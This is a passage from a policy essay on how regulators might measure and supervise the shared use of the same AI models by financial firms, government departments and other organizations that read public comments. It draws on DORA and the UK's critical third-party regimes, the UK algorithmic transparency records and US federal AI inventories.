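Authorities don't agree on how to define AI. Firms also label models inconsistently: some that buy a model and modify it call the result "third-party", while others call it "internally developed". Fewer than half of the authorities in the FSB's survey collect data every year, and none collects it more often. Many surveys are voluntary, and they generally leave out AI suppliers.

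The choice of measure also changes how concentrated the market looks. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the three most common model suppliers made up 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022 according to the FSB. In the more recent international survey by Cambridge Judge Business School, 76% of financial firms used OpenAI and 57% used Google. Those figures add up to 133%, so at least 33% of the firms used both. A firm that uses both may use one to write code and the other to read complaints, so these totals can't show whether two firms read complaints with the same model.

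Firms often can't fill the gaps themselves. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports the results of the latest survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Only 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of the AI systems they got from suppliers, compared with 77% for systems they had built, and 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. A town council is unlikely to know more about the models it rents than banks with large compliance departments do.

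The same survey suggests that a bank's opinion tools would get little attention from supervisors. Firms rated about 7% of their AI systems as highly material. Third parties supplied 53% of those systems and 39% of all systems, so only about one in ten third-party systems was highly material (0.07 × 0.53 / 0.39). Software that sorts customers' complaints by theme would probably not be rated highly material.

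There is also little evidence yet that shared AI has moved markets. The FSB says so directly, and slides by its staff member Oezcan (2025) describe the growth of AI in finance as "not yet transformational". When the Bank of England warned about AI again in July 2026, its main concerns were cyberattacks and high share prices, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026). Regulators therefore take the risk of shared misjudgement seriously in theory but have barely begun to measure it.

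### Critical third parties

Regulators have gone beyond surveys in addressing outages. The EU and the UK can each designate a supplier as critical to the financial system and oversee it directly, even though it isn't a bank.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, financial firms must keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers and report them, so authorities can see how many firms depend on each supplier. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) lists three of the criteria for designating a supplier as critical: its importance to the financial system, its role in essential financial activities, and the availability of alternatives. The authority overseeing a critical supplier can request information, inspect it and make recommendations, and in some circumstances the supplier can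 face fines.

In the UK, the Treasury designates suppliers, usually on the advice of the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA. The three regulators then oversee each designated supplier together. They can gather information, assess the supplier's resilience and make rules for it, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

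| Regime | Date | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| EU | November 2025 | 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft |
| UK, first group | July 2026 | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle |
| UK, second group | November 2026 | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 |

Neither list includes OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company that mainly develops AI models. Google and Microsoft sell access to models, but the UK chose them as providers of cloud services and technology. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the EU's DORA criteria in future and that some had shown interest in joining, but they gave no timetable. In the UK, Parliament's Treasury Committee has recommended designating AI providers as well as cloud companies, according to Financial Institutions News' *Government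 announces first critical third party designations* (2026).

Designating a model developer as a critical third party would do little about shared misjudgement, at least under the UK's rules. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that oversight covers only the resilience of the services these companies provide to financial firms. Many institutions use BlackRock's Aladdin platform to assess their investment risks, so an error in Aladdin could mislead all of them. The regulators' task is to keep such services running through disruption, and they have no general duty to check whether Aladdin's users are all making the same mistake.

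Even this limited power took years to establish. HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) explains that the Financial Policy Committee began monitoring the risk in 2017 and concluded in 2021 that regulators probably needed more direct oversight. Parliament passed the law in 2023, and oversight of the first four companies began in July 2026. In the EU, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though their list includes some of the companies' EU subsidiaries.

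### What the UK's register shows about models

UK government departments publish records of their algorithmic tools on a standard form, with fields for who owns the tool, what it does, how people check its output and which models it uses. Anyone can read the records, so in principle a resident could find out which departments use the same model to read their mail.

DSIT's record for Consult shows why the question about models matters. The entry under "external supplier involvement" is "No", because the government's own team built the tool, but the entry under "Models" is OpenAI's GPT-4o. Anyone who counted records by supplier would conclude that Consult depended on no outside company. If a second department bought a complaints tool that also used GPT-4o from a consultancy, the same count would list the consultancy and miss that both tools use the same model.

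The record is less useful for telling model versions apart. Its model version field contains "2024-02-01 - API Version", which identifies the connection to Microsoft's service. It can't be the model's version, because OpenAI didn't release GPT-4o until May 2024. Two departments could therefore both enter "GPT-4o" while using versions that sort comments differently. A record can also become outdated if the tool changes. This one dates from May 2025, and its page lists no later update.

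On the form, DSIT also answers questions about risks, citing biased training data, the difficulty of explaining a model's conclusions, and specialist language. These answers are sensible for a single tool, but DSIT doesn't mention what might happen if hundreds of consultations were analysed with it.

### Counting tools by model

Of the two UK consultation tools described earlier, one uses an OpenAI model and the other a Google model, although the evidence for the second comes from the Department for Transport's evaluation. Counting two tools reveals very little about government as a whole. A fuller count would have to include every tool used to read letters, consultations or feedback, and account for differences in size.

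Suppose there were ten such records, of which six named an OpenAI model, three a Google model and one an Anthropic model. Of the 45 possible pairs of tools, 15 would share OpenAI and three would share Google, so two tools chosen at random would have a 40% chance of relying on the same developer. But if the tool with the Anthropic model read 300,000 comments a year and the others read 5,000 each, Anthropic's model would read 87% of all comments. OpenAI's models, though named in most of the records, would read about 9%.

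Either figure could be the right one. Someone who writes to several departments would care about the chance that two of them share a model, while someone worried about how many people a single flaw could affect would want the number of comments. On the UK form, officials describe in their own words how often and how widely their department uses a tool. The records would be much easier to add up if officials also gave the number of texts processed each year.

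### The US inventories and "high-impact" AI

US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. These name vendors but not underlying models, so readers can count uses by supplier but not by model. The inventories also identify "high-impact" uses, broadly those where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a serious effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. Using software to decide who gets a disability payment would clearly qualify. Comment sorting usually would not, because officials write the rule and can read the comments themselves. EPA used this reasoning for the regional pilot described earlier.

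That reasoning is fair for a tool that only groups form letters. It is weaker if officials read only the tool's summary, since the summary is then their main evidence of what the public said. When a rule affects 47 million people, as the SNAP proposal did, a missed argument could matter a great deal. But even a stricter reading of "principal basis" would apply to each agency's tool separately. Ten agencies could use one model to sort their comments, and each could correctly say that its own use was not high-impact.

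### What would work outside finance

Financial regulators have authority over every bank and insurer in their territory. They can also measure harm, because losses eventually appear in a firm's accounts. Firms have to report serious incidents, so regulators can see patterns that no single firm could find in its own records. For example, DORA's first annual report found that third parties caused a third of technology failures (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

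Unlike financial firms, organizations that collect public, employee and customer opinion have no common supervisor. A council, a warehouse and a shoe retailer answer to different authorities, and usually no authority checks how well they read comments. If a council misses a comment about a carer, its accountants won't notice a loss, and there is no incident to report.

A general AI regulator could fill part of this gap. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the UK government proposed in October 2026 to give itself broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The proposal is an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, so its likely targets are hacking and sabotage. Testing a developer's model would also not show how a vendor's instructions affect it, or what an official finally reads.

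Governments are better placed to supervise their own departments. They can require every department to name the model and exact version it uses to read the public's comments, and assign one team to compare the answers, without creating a new regulator. The case for supervising employers and retailers is weaker. A blind spot that unrelated employers share may do little direct harm, as with the twenty canteens, and customers can often switch to another retailer.

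The system-wide exercise may be the most useful thing to borrow from finance. The Bank of England has used one to explore how a large group of firms would react to the same hypothetical shock, and whether they would all be forced to sell at once. For opinion tools, a central team could send the same 200 test comments, of the kind suggested in the discussion of hiring, to every department's tool. The team could then measure ρ directly instead of inferring it from the number of tools that share a model. Judging by what Consult costs to run, the exercise should also be cheap. The team would need to write new comments each year, because vendors could otherwise adjust their products to pass.

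### What it would cost

Reporting takes time, and someone has to pay for the people who read the reports. The UK's financial regulators are seeking views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Banks can absorb such costs more easily than parish councils. The burden would be much smaller if vendors did the reporting. In the earlier example of 40 vendors that each serve 500 employers, there would be 40 returns from vendors instead of 20,000 from employers, many of whom don't know which model they use.

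Openness also creates a security problem. The Bank of England warns that if many important firms use models with the same weakness, one kind of attack could work on all of them. A public list of which department uses which version would help an attacker find departments that share a weakness, and would show a campaigner which version to practise on before submitting thousands of fake comments. Departments could publish the developer's name and keep the exact version in a file for auditors. Outsiders could then count tools by developer but could not repeat a test. Consult's prompts are already public, so the extra risk from naming its version is probably small.

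The hardest problem is deciding what result would justify action. A bank's stress test produces a loss in pounds, which supervisors can compare with the bank's capital. The test comments would produce a finding such as "14 of 20 tools dropped the sentence about the carer", and there is no agreed number at which that becomes unacceptable. A count of shared models alone would help a supervisor even less, because sharing a model isn't itself a harm. As the earlier arithmetic showed, if councils replaced an accurate shared model with worse tools of their own, they would rarely all miss the same concern, but each council would miss more concerns.
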